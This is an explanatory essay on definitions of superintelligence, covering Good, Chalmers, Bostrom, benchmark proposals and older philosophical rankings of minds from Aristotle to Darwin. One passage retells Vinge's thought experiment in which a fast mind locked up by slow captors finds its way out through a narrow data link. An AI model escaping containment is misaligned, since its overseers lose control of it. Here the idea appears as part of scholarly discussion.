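# Definitions of superintelligence and of the grades of mind above the human

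## What is being compared when one mind is called more intelligent than another?

Superintelligence usually means a mind that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, a wording close to the one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made standard. Most writers have an artificial mind in view and call it artificial superintelligence, or ASI, though the idea also allows for an enhanced human. Because the definition compares a mind with human minds, we need to know what people mean by intelligence, and whether minds with different strengths can be ranked at all, to understand it.

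### Performance, narrow and general

AI researchers mostly treat intelligence as a measure of how well something achieves its goals. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two theorists who had gathered more than seventy earlier definitions, condensed them in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts and gets feedback, such as a person, a rat or a program. An environment is whatever the agent has to cope with, and a number called the reward records how well the agent is doing. The reward can stand for points in a video game or gold mined. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) also discusses a rival definition by Pei Wang, in which intelligence is the capacity to adapt while short of knowledge and resources. By that definition, a system that succeeds because it knew everything in advance would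 presumably show little intelligence.

The words "wide range" matter because, where nothing happens at random, no single environment can serve as a good test of intelligence, as Alexander (2019) proved in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*. If a capable agent plays in the environment once and we record every move, we can build a second agent that repeats those moves in order and ignores everything it sees. Both agents collect exactly the same total reward, so only a test that includes other environments would show the difference between them.

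AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, each outdo people in one domain but are no use outside it, so their ability is called narrow. General ability means performing well, or learning to, across a very wide range of tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates systems on two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance (depth) is how well a system does at a task compared with people, and generality (breadth) is the range of tasks over which it reaches a given level of performance. The paper classes AlphaGo as narrow, with performance at Go on a level with the top one per cent of skilled adults.

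Their breadth has only two values, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead uses five levels, the highest of which is mastery of the full range of human cognitive tasks. Five levels seem better, because a system can be much broader than a Go program and still much narrower than a person.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general ability at about the human level. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Legg, who came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. AGI has never had an agreed threshold, partly because "human level" means little until someone chooses which humans to compare the system with. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper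 secondary education. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar set a stricter standard in a definition that appears in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which requires an AI to be better than "the smartest humans" at every cognitive skill.

The phrase "better than the average human" doesn't specify which people are being compared. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that it also doesn't specify the tasks or the conditions of access and effort. For example, comparing a system with an accountant who has a spreadsheet is a different test from comparing it with one who doesn't.

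Some authors would stop using humans as the standard altogether. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people cannot define generality because they are not general themselves, since they routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for machines. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialised capabilities that selective pressures happened to shape, so there is no reason to treat it as the natural standard. Both arguments have merit for theory and engineering. But a standard need not be natural to be usable, and calling a machine superhuman requires comparing it with some human.

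### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Speculation about machines above the human level is older than the term AGI. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, noted that for over a century people had commanded physical power far beyond that of their own muscles, and asked whether machines might similarly surpass the brain. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the first influential definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

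That argument depends on only one of the activities in the definition, designing machines. A machine that did this better than every engineer but was bad at poetry would not count as ultraintelligent, yet it might start the same process.

The phrase "any man however clever" in Good's definition sets the standard at the best individual and leaves out people working together. A machine could outperform every living physicist individually and still do less physics than all of them combined. Good had already raised a similar question about machines in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He wrote that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether to count them as one machine or several.

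He also did not list the intellectual activities. His remarks on chess suggest that he cared about how a result was achieved. He thought a program that beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap would have won "a hollow victory", and he proposed shuffling the pieces on the first rank so that memorised openings would be useless.

Good attached no number to "far". The closest he came was an estimate of the machine's value in money, which measures its effects rather than its intelligence. He took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth 100,000 million pounds to the world, and thought that a million times as much, a "megakeynes", might not be extravagant for the machine, although he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

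Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three grades of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This last standard is usable only if someone can measure the distance in intelligence between two minds.

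### Order, ratio and partial order

The claim that A is more intelligent than B often only ranks them, without showing how large the difference is. Much of the available measurement has the same limitation. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention, and propose to report the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms on each. Once a system outperforms everyone in the sample, the percentage cannot rise, however much the system improves.

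Chalmers's mouse comparison requires more than an order, since it compares gaps. A ratio requires still more, because "A has twice as much as B" makes sense only where there is a unit and a true zero. Physical power, Ashby's example, has both, so a 200-kilowatt engine delivers twice what a 100-kilowatt engine does. Time also has both, so the ratio is meaningful when *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a superintelligence should do the work of tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time or less.

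Intelligence is hard to quantify. Chalmers assumes that speed alone adds nothing to intelligence, and then imagines machines that each build a successor "10% more intelligent" than themselves. That percentage requires a numerical scale for intelligence. Chalmers acknowledges that his argument rests on the simplifying assumption of a measure that assigns a value to every system, and that someone might hold that there is no single property to measure.

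Some pairs of minds may have no order either. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and AI, gives an example of a coder with scores of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer with scores of 1 and 9. If two AI systems had those scores, a cautious rule would rank one system above another if it scored at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. By that rule, a system with scores of 9 and 2 ranks above the coder. But neither the coder nor the writer ranks above the other, and they are not equal. An order with such gaps is called a partial order.

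One can force an answer by turning each pair of scores into a single number, but then the method of combination decides who wins. Add a generalist who scores 4 at both:

| System | Coding | Writing | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Writer | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Generalist | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The ordinary average ranks the specialists first, while the harmonic mean (two divided by the sum of 1/coding and 1/writing) puts the generalist far ahead. Imas and colleagues use the harmonic mean because in their firms a weakness in one skill holds back the whole job. Neither average suits a buyer who needs only code. For humans, psychologists have an empirical candidate for the single number, the general factor *g*, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others.

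Adding abilities to the list never makes it possible to rank two minds that couldn't be ranked before, and it can make it impossible to rank two that could. The same model contains coordinators, who score 1 at both coding and writing, so the coder ranks above them on those two abilities. But coordinators score 0.97 at making a team work together, against the coder's 0.75, so once that ability is added, neither ranks above the other. Good described a real case of this in 1965, when machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation and people had more imagination.

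Alexander tried to solve this problem with election theory, treating each environment as a voter that votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it. A unanimous vote settles the comparison, but a split vote needs a rule. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with finitely many voters, any rule that respects unanimous preferences and decides between each pair of options using only how voters rank that pair must always copy one particular voter, called a dictator. Here the dictator would be a single environment, which is the kind of test the blind agent can pass.

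With infinitely many environments, some rules rank every pair of agents without a dictator. These rules depend on a free ultrafilter, an object that mathematicians can prove exists but cannot give an explicit example of, so for now nobody can use them to compare two actual machines. Alexander allows that other solutions might exist, because the environments' votes are related in ways that Arrow's theorem does not cover.

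Good's "all" now seems less like an exaggeration, because a mind that is ahead on every ability comes out ahead under any sensible way of combining them, and nobody has to agree on weights. The superintelligent AI in the illustrative economy of Imas and colleagues likewise exceeds every human at both tasks and at coordination. Under definitions that say "virtually all", someone again has to decide which shortfalls are small enough to ignore.

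### Degree and kind

Two minds differ in degree when both have an ability but one has more of it. For example, one person may be able to repeat nine digits after one hearing and another only seven. Two minds differ in kind when one has an ability that the other lacks altogether, as a person can read and a dog cannot. A ratio cannot express a difference in kind, because the dog's reading score is zero and no multiple of zero equals the person's score.

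Genewein and colleagues place AGI and ASI on a continuum of intelligence, so the difference between them is one of degree. Yet some of the advantages they list for digital minds look like differences in kind. For example, a program's memory can be copied exactly, so a new copy starts with all the experience of the original. Humans cannot pass on experience this way at all. If intelligence is scored by performance on tasks, however, this difference may still show up only as faster learning.

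A mind's abilities are distinct from the processes that produce them. Burnell and colleagues think artificial systems will probably have cognitive processes that humans lack, but they score only what a system accomplishes. A pocket calculator, for example, performs addition, though by a process that no brain uses. Whether two minds differ in kind or only in degree also depends on how the ability is described. Apes do not write at all, but they do communicate, though less than we do. So we can assess a claim that some mind differs from ours in kind only if the claim specifies the ability.

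### Performance and consciousness

None of these comparisons requires the more intelligent mind to feel anything. The distinction between intelligence and feeling goes back at least to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether a computer could think. As Good recounts, Turing set metaphysical questions aside and defined thinking, for his purposes, as the ability to answer questions over a teleprinter much as a human would. Good took a similar approach to the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they had motives, and added that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all.

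Morris and colleagues make it a principle that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities, not processes, so it requires neither consciousness nor sentience (the capacity to feel). Chalmers gives the clearest reason for this, which is that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block had argued that even a perfect emulation of a human brain might lack a mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but his argument does not depend on refuting them, because he stipulates that intelligence is a matter of behaviour.

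A person can therefore expect superintelligence and deny machine consciousness without contradiction. Alexander Lerchner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, argues that no computational system will ever become conscious. In 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Paper Argues LLMs Will Never Be Conscious*, the reporter saw an apparent conflict between this argument and what the heads of AI companies, including Google DeepMind's, say about the coming of AGI. There is no conflict if AGI is defined by performance. Lerchner also co-authored *From AGI to ASI*.

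Some dissenters want inner workings back in the definition. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) objects that performance definitions give researchers no idea what to build, and that benchmarks stand in for the capacity of interest without measuring it. Alexander's blind agent shows that the second objection is fair for any one fixed test. The objection has less force against a wide range of tasks that the system has never met, where replaying old answers fails. It also concerns how a system gets its results, which is a separate question from whether the system has experiences. Good kept the question of experience separate too. His 1965 list of ethical problems included two that no performance score can answer: whether a machine could feel pain, and whether one should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it becomes obsolete.

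## How did earlier philosophers rank reason, intellect and higher minds?

Philosophers were ranking minds more than two thousand years before anyone tried to score intelligence. They usually ranked a mind by which powers it has or how it comes to know things, and seldom by how well it performs. Among the best-known rankings, only one, from the nineteenth century, is mainly about amounts of ability.

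### Aristotle's kinds of soul

In *De Anima* (fourth century BC), Aristotle ranked living things by the powers of their souls. By a soul he meant whatever makes a certain sort of body alive, so plants have souls too. If an eye were an animal, he explained, sight would be its soul, and an eye that has lost its sight is an eye only in name, like the eye of a statue.

For Aristotle, a plant's soul has a single power, nutrition, which covers feeding, growth and reproduction. Animals also have perception. They all have at least the sense of touch, and with it desire, because whatever perceives can feel pleasure and pain and so wants some things and avoids others. Many animals can also move from place to place. Human beings can also think, and Aristotle allows that there may be another order of thinking beings "like man or superior to him".

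Each soul in this series includes the powers of the soul below it. Aristotle compares the series to geometrical figures, since a perceiving soul contains the power of nutrition just as a square potentially contains the two triangles formed by drawing its diagonal. Animals share plants' power of nutrition and can also perceive, so we can rank them above plants without choosing weights for their powers.

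He also doubts that one definition of soul could tell us much. A definition of "figure" that fits every figure leaves out what is specific to triangles. He thinks it equally absurd to define soul in general and stop there, and would rather ask separately what the soul of a plant, an animal or a human being is.

In the third book of *On the Soul*, Aristotle explains what thought adds to perception. We notice through the senses that flesh is warm, but we need the mind to grasp what it is to be flesh, or what it is for a line to be straight. Strain also affects the senses and the mind differently. After a very loud noise we hear badly for a while, whereas thinking hard about something highly intelligible makes it easier to think about simpler things.

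Thought also makes a new kind of error possible. Aristotle holds that we are never mistaken in seeing that something white is ahead, but we may be mistaken in taking it for a man. Thinking joins one thing to another, and we can join them wrongly. In his view, other animals have no beliefs, and so no false ones. Ranking minds by how few errors they make might therefore place the lower soul above the rational one.

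Aristotle's series of powers is less orderly at the top. He says that whatever has reason also has all the other powers, but only "among mortal beings". He also says that mind seems to be a very different kind of soul, which can exist apart from the rest. In a later, famously obscure chapter, he describes an active mind that makes things thinkable as light makes colours visible, and calls it deathless and everlasting.

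Readers have never agreed on whether this active mind belongs to each human being or is a god. Christopher Shields concludes in *The Active Mind of De Anima iii 5* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) that nobody can settle the question with confidence from the wording. One phrase near the end of the chapter, "without this nothing thinks", has four possible readings in Greek. Franz Brentano wrote some seventy pages on the chapter, almost five for each line. The chapter is therefore weak evidence that Aristotle ranked a separate mind above ours, since he may have meant a higher part of our own.

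### Reason and intellect in Aquinas

In *Question 79. The intellectual powers*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who adapted much of Aristotle's philosophy to Christianity, ranks the human intellect lowest of all, below the angels' and God's. He says that it begins like a blank tablet. He also argues that some higher intellect must exist, because human beings understand only in part and have to pass from not understanding to understanding. In his view, whatever has a quality incompletely and changeably presupposes something that has it completely and without change.

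That principle is hard to accept today, since lukewarm water is no evidence that something perfectly hot exists. But the ranking does not depend on it, because we can ask how a higher mind would differ from ours even if no such mind exists.

Aquinas ranks angels above humans by the way each mind arrives at the truth. Aristotle's rule, by which the higher soul has all the powers of the lower and one more, would put humans above angels, because in Aquinas's account an angel has only intellect and will, while a human has both and also perceives, feeds and grows.

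He explains the principle in *Whether the reason is distinct from the intellect?*, an article from the same part of the *Summa*. To understand is simply to grasp a truth, while to reason is to go from one thing understood to another to reach a truth. Reasoning is to understanding as movement is to rest, or as acquiring something is to having it. Human beings must reason to acquire the truths that angels already have.

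Reason and intellect are nevertheless a single power in us, because the same nature moves a thing to its place and keeps it there. Human reasoning starts from first principles that we understand without argument, and we check our results by working back to those principles. People therefore have a small share of the kind of understanding that angels have of everything they know.

In *Of The Mode Of Angelic Knowledge*, Aquinas says that an angel who knows a principle sees at once everything that follows from it, as we see an object and its reflection in a mirror at the same moment. He considers the objection that angels ought to be able to reason, since a higher power can do whatever a lower one can. He answers that angels understand syllogisms and see effects in their causes, but never learn anything new that way. An angel therefore differs from a very fast reasoner, who would still go through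 the steps of an argument.

Aquinas also ranks the angels among themselves, by how few concepts they need to understand things. In *Whether the higher angels understand by more universal species than the lower*, "species" means roughly a concept, the form through which a mind knows things. God knows everything through one, his own essence. Angels need several, and lower angels need more than higher ones. Aquinas sees something similar in people, some of whom cannot follow a point until somebody explains every detail, while others grasp many things from a few. An angel can attend at one time only to what falls under one concept, so broader concepts let it consider more at once.

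Aquinas considers general knowledge a strength when it means knowing each particular thing fully through one concept that covers them all, but a defect when it means knowing only a thing's general nature. Someone who knows only that a man is an animal, for example, does not know much about him.

Of all these rankings, Aquinas's comes closest to a quantity, since someone could in principle count an angel's concepts. But he gives no numbers, and the count would measure how few concepts a mind needs to know what it knows, so two angels could know the same truths and still hold different ranks.

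It is unclear whether Aquinas's angels differ from humans in kind. He says that their power of knowledge is not of a different genus from human reason, and compares the two as perfect and imperfect. He also says that other animals cannot reach the truth that reason seeks at all, which puts the difference in kind between humans and other animals. Angels and humans can know some of the same truths, but angels know them without any steps, which looks like a different kind of activity.

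### Spinoza's three kinds of knowledge

Baruch Spinoza made a similar distinction in his *Ethics* (1677) without needing any angels. He ranked ways of knowing that are all open to the same human being. The passage usually cited is a note to *Part II Proposition 40*, where he names three of them:

- Imagination, or opinion, comes from haphazard experience or from signs, such as words that we have heard or read.
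- Reason comes from notions that everybody shares and from adequate ideas of the properties of things, meaning ideas that are complete and not fragmentary.
- Intuitive knowledge goes from an adequate idea of certain attributes of God to knowledge of the essence of things.

Spinoza illustrates all of them with one arithmetic problem. Given three numbers, find a fourth that is to the third as the second is to the first. For 1, 2 and 3, the answer is 6.

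Merchants multiply the second number by the third and divide by the first, which gives 2 × 3 ÷ 1 = 6. If they do this only because a teacher told them to, or because it has always worked with small numbers, they have knowledge by imagination.

Someone who knows the same thing by reason can prove the rule. In modern notation, if the four numbers are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the problem requires that *a*/*b* = *c*/*d*. Multiplying both sides by *bd* gives *ad* = *bc*, so *d* = *bc*/*a*. Spinoza refers to Euclid for the proof.

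With numbers as simple as 1, 2 and 3, however, nobody needs the rule or the proof. We see in one glance that 2 is twice 1, so the fourth number must be twice 3. This is Spinoza's example of intuitive knowledge, and he says we see the answer "much more clearly" this way.

All three people answer 6, but they differ in what else they can do. Suppose a merchant misremembers the rule, multiplies the first number by the third and divides by the second. He gets 1.5, and if he has only his teacher's word to rely on, he can't notice the mistake. Someone who has the proof can notice it, and also knows that the rule will hold for numbers nobody has tried. Spinoza himself puts the main boundary between imagination and the other two kinds of knowledge, reason and intuition. He thinks that only imagination can lead us into falsehood, and that what we know by reason or intuition is necessarily true.

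In Spinoza's ranking, a higher kind of knowledge need not solve more problems. His example is finding a fourth number that has the same ratio to the third as the second has to the first. If the first three numbers are 14, 35 and 22, few people see the answer at a glance, but a merchant who has memorised the rule multiplies 35 by 22, divides 770 by 14 and gets 55. A person who relied only on intuition, the highest kind of knowledge, would do worse at the market than the merchant. This suggests that Spinoza was not ranking amounts of ability.

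Spinoza's intuition also falls short of the understanding Aquinas ascribed to angels. Spinoza writes that we "infer" the fourth number in a proportion from the ratio we see, so intuition still involves one short step. On Aquinas's account, an angel who understood what a proportion is would see the fourth number, the rule for finding it and everything else that follows, without inferring any of it.

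Spinoza and Aquinas both find fault with general concepts that lose detail, although Spinoza seems to treat breadth as a sign of weakness and Aquinas treats it as a sign of strength. Spinoza thinks that words like "man" and "horse" stand for confused ideas, because the human body can form only so many distinct images at once. When we have seen too many men to picture each of them, the small differences blur and we keep only what struck us most often. One person ends up thinking of man as an animal that stands upright, another as a featherless biped and a third as a rational animal. The proof of the merchant's rule is general in a better way, because it applies to each particular case without leaving anything out.

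### Kant's intuitive intellect

In *Critique of Judgment §§75-77* (1790), Kant drew the same contrast between working in steps and seeing the whole at once. He described a higher intellect and denied that human beings have it. The vocabulary had changed since Aquinas, for whom reason is the slow human way of reaching what intellect grasps at once. Kant called the faculty that works with concepts the understanding, and placed reason above it.

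Kant distinguishes the understanding, by which we apply concepts to objects that the senses supply, from reason, by which we look for an ultimate ground that depends on nothing else, such as a being that exists necessarily. We can never know such a ground, because no object that the senses supply matches the idea. Kant concludes that these ideas of reason can guide our inquiries but cannot give us knowledge of objects. Reason, the higher faculty, therefore reaches further than the understanding but gives us no knowledge of the world without it, a relation that cannot be expressed as a difference in amount.

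Kant calls our understanding discursive, which means that it goes from general concepts to particular things. A general concept does not determine the particulars. The merchant's rule covers every problem of its type, but he cannot work out tomorrow's prices from it and has to go to the market to find them. Kant thinks that all human knowledge is like this, and that it is, as far as we can see, a fortunate accident that the things we meet fit together under our concepts.

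Kant contrasts our intellect, which depends on images, with an intuitive intellect that he calls the *intellectus archetypus*, or archetypal intellect. An intuitive intellect would go from the whole to the parts. It would need nothing from the senses, and nothing about the particulars would seem accidental to it.

This higher mind would lack our distinction between what is possible and what is actual. Kant traces that distinction to our two separate sources of knowledge. Concepts alone let us think of a thing that does not exist, while through the senses we meet things that do. A mind without this division would know only actual objects and could not think that one of them might never have existed. Kant adds that a purely rational being would likewise have no use for the word "ought", because it would always do what it should. So Aristotle's rule fails here too, since the higher mind cannot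 do everything the lower one can.

Kant claims only that the idea of such an intellect contains no contradiction, not that one exists or even that he can prove it possible. He admits that we conceive of it negatively, as an intellect that is not discursive. He uses the idea to show that some features of the world as we see it may come from our own way of thinking.

Kant's example is life. He says we cannot make sense of an organism unless we regard it as if someone had designed it, because its parts seem to depend on a plan of the whole. He argues that this is a fact about us, and that an intellect different in kind might see how mechanical causes suffice. But no human being, he says, can hope to explain by mechanical causes alone how even a blade of grass comes about, and neither could any finite reason of the same quality as ours, "no matter how much it may surpass ours in degree".

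Kant's example looks weaker now that human beings have discovered natural selection, which explains how organisms can become well fitted to their lives without a designer. Kant's defenders can reply that he was asking how the parts of an organism make up a whole, and that natural selection can begin only once there are living things that reproduce. This reply saves part of his claim, but even if minds can differ in kind as he thought, it is very hard to name in advance something that human reasoning will never reach.

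### Darwin on degree and kind

Aristotle ranked souls by the powers they have, and the other three ranked ways of knowing, so amounts of ability played almost no part in their rankings. Darwin argued in *Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental faculties of humans and animals "do not differ in kind, although immensely in degree". If he is right that humans and other animals share the same abilities in different amounts, the older boundary between them is in the wrong place or does not exist.

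In the chapter *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, Darwin set out to show that there is "no fundamental difference" between humans and the higher mammals in their mental faculties. He thought that if human powers were wholly unlike those of every other animal, we could never convince ourselves that they had developed gradually. He pointed out that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is much wider than the one between an ape and a human, yet countless gradations fill the wider gap.

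Much of Darwin's evidence comes from observing animals. Young birds practise their songs for ten or eleven months, much as children babble, and the song of one species varies between districts like a dialect. He infers from dogs' dreaming that a long series of ideas can pass through a mind without words. On a still day, his dog growled whenever a light breeze moved an open parasol on the lawn. Darwin supposed that the dog had reasoned, rapidly and unconsciously, that movement without a visible cause meant a stranger was near.

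The birds are good evidence that humans are not the only animals with an instinct to learn an art. The parasol is weaker evidence, because an unexpected movement might simply have startled the dog. Darwin says the dog would have ignored the parasol if a person had been standing beside it, but he does not report testing this.

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin accepts that articulate language is peculiar to human beings, which concedes more than the book's main claim might suggest. Since parrots can pronounce words, he says the difference lies in our "large power of connecting definite sounds with definite ideas". The word "large" makes the difference one of amount, and monkeys do have signal cries that warn of danger. But Darwin also says that nobody can carry on a long and complex train of thought without words, any more than a long calculation without figures or algebra.

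Darwin said least about self-consciousness, abstraction and general ideas, the faculties that mattered most in the older rankings. Several writers of his time had argued that these faculties separate humans completely from other animals, but Darwin thought it useless to discuss them because hardly two authors agreed on what the words meant. He did ask whether we can be sure that an old dog never reflects on past hunts, which would be a form of self-consciousness. He also repeated Ludwig Büchner's remark that an overworked Australian woman with few abstract words could hardly reflect on her own existence, which is a Victorian prejudice and not evidence.

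The complaint about definitions is fair, but without a good definition of abstraction, nobody can show that dogs have a smaller amount of it, any more than that they lack it. General ideas are what separate the person who can prove the rule of proportion from the merchant who has memorised it. An animal that has learned from experience what usually follows has something like Spinoza's lowest kind of knowledge. Darwin makes a reasonable case that humans and other animals share that much, but he offers no example of an animal that knows why something must always be so.

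Darwin's best reply would be that dogs reason a little. He says that retrievers reason "to a certain extent" without language, so a dog and a mathematician might differ only in how far their reasoning goes. This works if the ability in question is reasoning. If the ability is proving that a rule holds for every number, the dog has none of it, and the difference is one of kind. Darwin can accept this and keep his theory of descent. A language can grow one word at a time until its speakers can state a general rule, which their ancestors could not do at all.

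Some naturalists wanted to place humans in a kingdom of their own, beside the animals and the plants. Darwin answered that no difference in degree, however great, would justify this. He compared a scale insect with an ant, which belong to the same class even though the mental gap between them is greater than the gap between humans and the highest of the other mammals, though "of a somewhat different kind". This is a good argument against a separate human kingdom, but it also implies that a difference in kind between minds wouldn't justify one, since two insects can differ in this way and remain in one class. Darwin could have granted that only humans prove theorems without weakening his case for common descent.

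## What did Bostrom mean by superintelligence?

A mind could surpass ours by thinking faster or by thinking better. Writers on intelligent machines already distinguished between these possibilities when Bostrom published his first definition of superintelligence. He kept the distinction, but later changed his mind about which systems could count as superintelligent and whom to compare them with.

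### Vinge's fast dog

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called a human-like mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity". He used the term in an argument about locking up dangerous machines. He imagined a person locked in their house, whose captors think a million times more slowly and can be reached only through a narrow data link. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out after some years of their own time. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the captors.

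"Strong superhumanity" would be more than a human-level mind running faster. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like, but he asked whether a dog that thought extremely fast would gain any insight of the human kind from a thousand years of "doggy living".

He clearly expected the answer to be no. The question is Darwin's problem with time added. Extra time might let a dog work through a mathematician's proof if dogs have a little of every ability the proof requires, but not if they lack one entirely. Nobody has run the experiment, but no dog has made any progress towards a proof in ten years, which is long enough for progress to show.

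Vinge also thought that a mind that only got faster, without growing in capacity, would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. At a millionfold speed-up, three thousand years pass in just over a day of outside time, and he expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate much faster than speech allows.

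### How the definition changed

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields. Among these fields he named social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science. Such an intellect could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a piece of cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious.

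Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community, although they do things that no individual can. He said that they are not intellects and that they are much worse than a single brain at many things. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The second reason is more convincing because it applies his definition, whereas the first assumes that we already know what an intellect is.

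Bostrom (1998) kept almost the same definition in *FAQ*, a short entry he posted online that August, and added a distinction very like Vinge's. Weak superintelligence is a human-like brain running faster, perhaps an upload (a copy of someone's brain in a computer). Strong superintelligence is also better in quality. Like Vinge, he used the example of a dog, but he was more cautious. He wrote only that "some people think" there could be minds that no human brain could match at any speed, and added that the distinction might not be "at all clear-cut".

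Weak superintelligence fits awkwardly with the main definition. An ordinary person who thought a thousand times faster would not obviously become wiser or more charming than the wisest and most charming people alive. Someone who takes the definition's list of fields seriously might therefore deny that a fast human mind is a superintelligence.

In *Superintelligence*, the book that made the term widely known, Bostrom (2014) gave two more wordings and dropped the list. The second chapter tentatively defines a superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The wording in the third chapter is slightly different.

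| Wording | Compared with | Breadth | Abilities named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | Practically every field | Scientific creativity, general wisdom, social skills |
| Bostrom, 2014, chapter 2 | Humans | Virtually all domains of interest | None |
| Bostrom, 2014, chapter 3 | The best current human minds | Many very general cognitive domains | None |

Bostrom drops the comparison with the best humans in one chapter and restores it in the next. There he also adds the word "current", which keeps the standard from rising if people become cleverer. The later definition is also slightly narrower, since "many very general" domains could be fewer than "virtually all" of them.

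The removal of wisdom from the definition matters more. In the book, Bostrom distinguishes intelligence from wisdom, which he describes as the ability to get the important things approximately right. He imagines a huge, well-coordinated organisation that can run most businesses and invent most technologies, but takes no proper precautions against disaster, grows explosively for a short time and then collapses. If it were capable enough, he would still call it a superintelligence. Under the 1998 wording, it would be at least a doubtful case. Some critics make the separate, stronger charge that he shifts between meanings of intelligence.

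Bostrom also changed what he meant by "strong" between 1998 and 2014. In the fourth chapter of his 2014 book, he graphs machine ability over time against two baselines. The human baseline is what a representative adult can do with the information and tools available in a developed country. The civilisation baseline is the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. He fixes both at their levels in about 2014 and uses "strong superintelligence" for anything vastly above the civilisation baseline. This definition apparently allows a copy of a human mind to be strong if it runs fast enough to outdo everyone together, whereas the 1998 definition excluded such a copy at any speed.

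### Speed superintelligence

In the book, Bostrom replaces weak and strong superintelligence with three forms. The easiest to define is speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. By "much" he means something like multiple orders of magnitude, so at least a hundred times.

His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working computer model built from a detailed scan of a particular person's brain. It would think as that person did, and engineers could speed it up by running it on faster hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor of 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second, which is ten million times faster. An emulation would not necessarily think ten million times faster, because the computer has to do the work of billions of neurons operating at once.

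To find how much time such a mind experiences, multiply the outside time by the speed-up. At a thousandfold speed-up, one calendar day holds 1,000 days of thought, or about 2.7 years:

| Outside event | At 1,000 times | At 10,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| One day | 2.7 years | 27 years | 2,700 years |
| A week-long laboratory experiment | 19 years | 190 years | 19,000 years |
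| A light signal to the far side of the Earth | 1.1 minutes | 11 minutes | 19 hours |

A mind running a thousand times faster than a human's would finish a four-year doctorate in about a day and a half. Bostrom says an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon and watch a dropped teacup fall for several hours. The fall would seem to last closer to an hour and a quarter, since a cup takes under half a second to fall a metre.

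The last two rows of the table show the main limits on a fast mind. It cannot make a bacterial culture grow faster, so if its work depended on experiments, it would spend most of its time waiting. Bostrom expects it to prefer working with digital objects, or with very small tools, which can move faster than large ones. At a millionfold speed-up, sending a message across the world would feel as slow as a long flight does to us, so fast minds that needed to talk often would have to be in the same building.

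Chalmers assumed that speed alone adds nothing to intelligence, and on that view none of this is superintelligence. The disagreement is partly about whether time counts as part of performance. If one engineer solves a problem in a day and another takes 1,000 days to solve it, an employer with a deadline will consider the first far better, but an examiner who allows unlimited time would give both the same mark.

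### Collective superintelligence

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom counts firms, countries and humanity as a whole as cognitive systems of this collective type, so a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform existing organisations as well as the best individuals. This reverses part of his 1998 position, because a company could now in principle be a superintelligence. No existing company qualifies, since existing companies are among the systems a superintelligence must outperform.

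Groups do well when they can divide a problem into parts, work on the parts at the same time and check each one separately, as when different engineers design different components of a space shuttle. Adding members, finding better ones or organising them better can improve a group. Identical copies of a program could also share one goal, which human groups almost never do, and exchange memories, so that a billion copies might all know whatever any of them had learned in the past hour.

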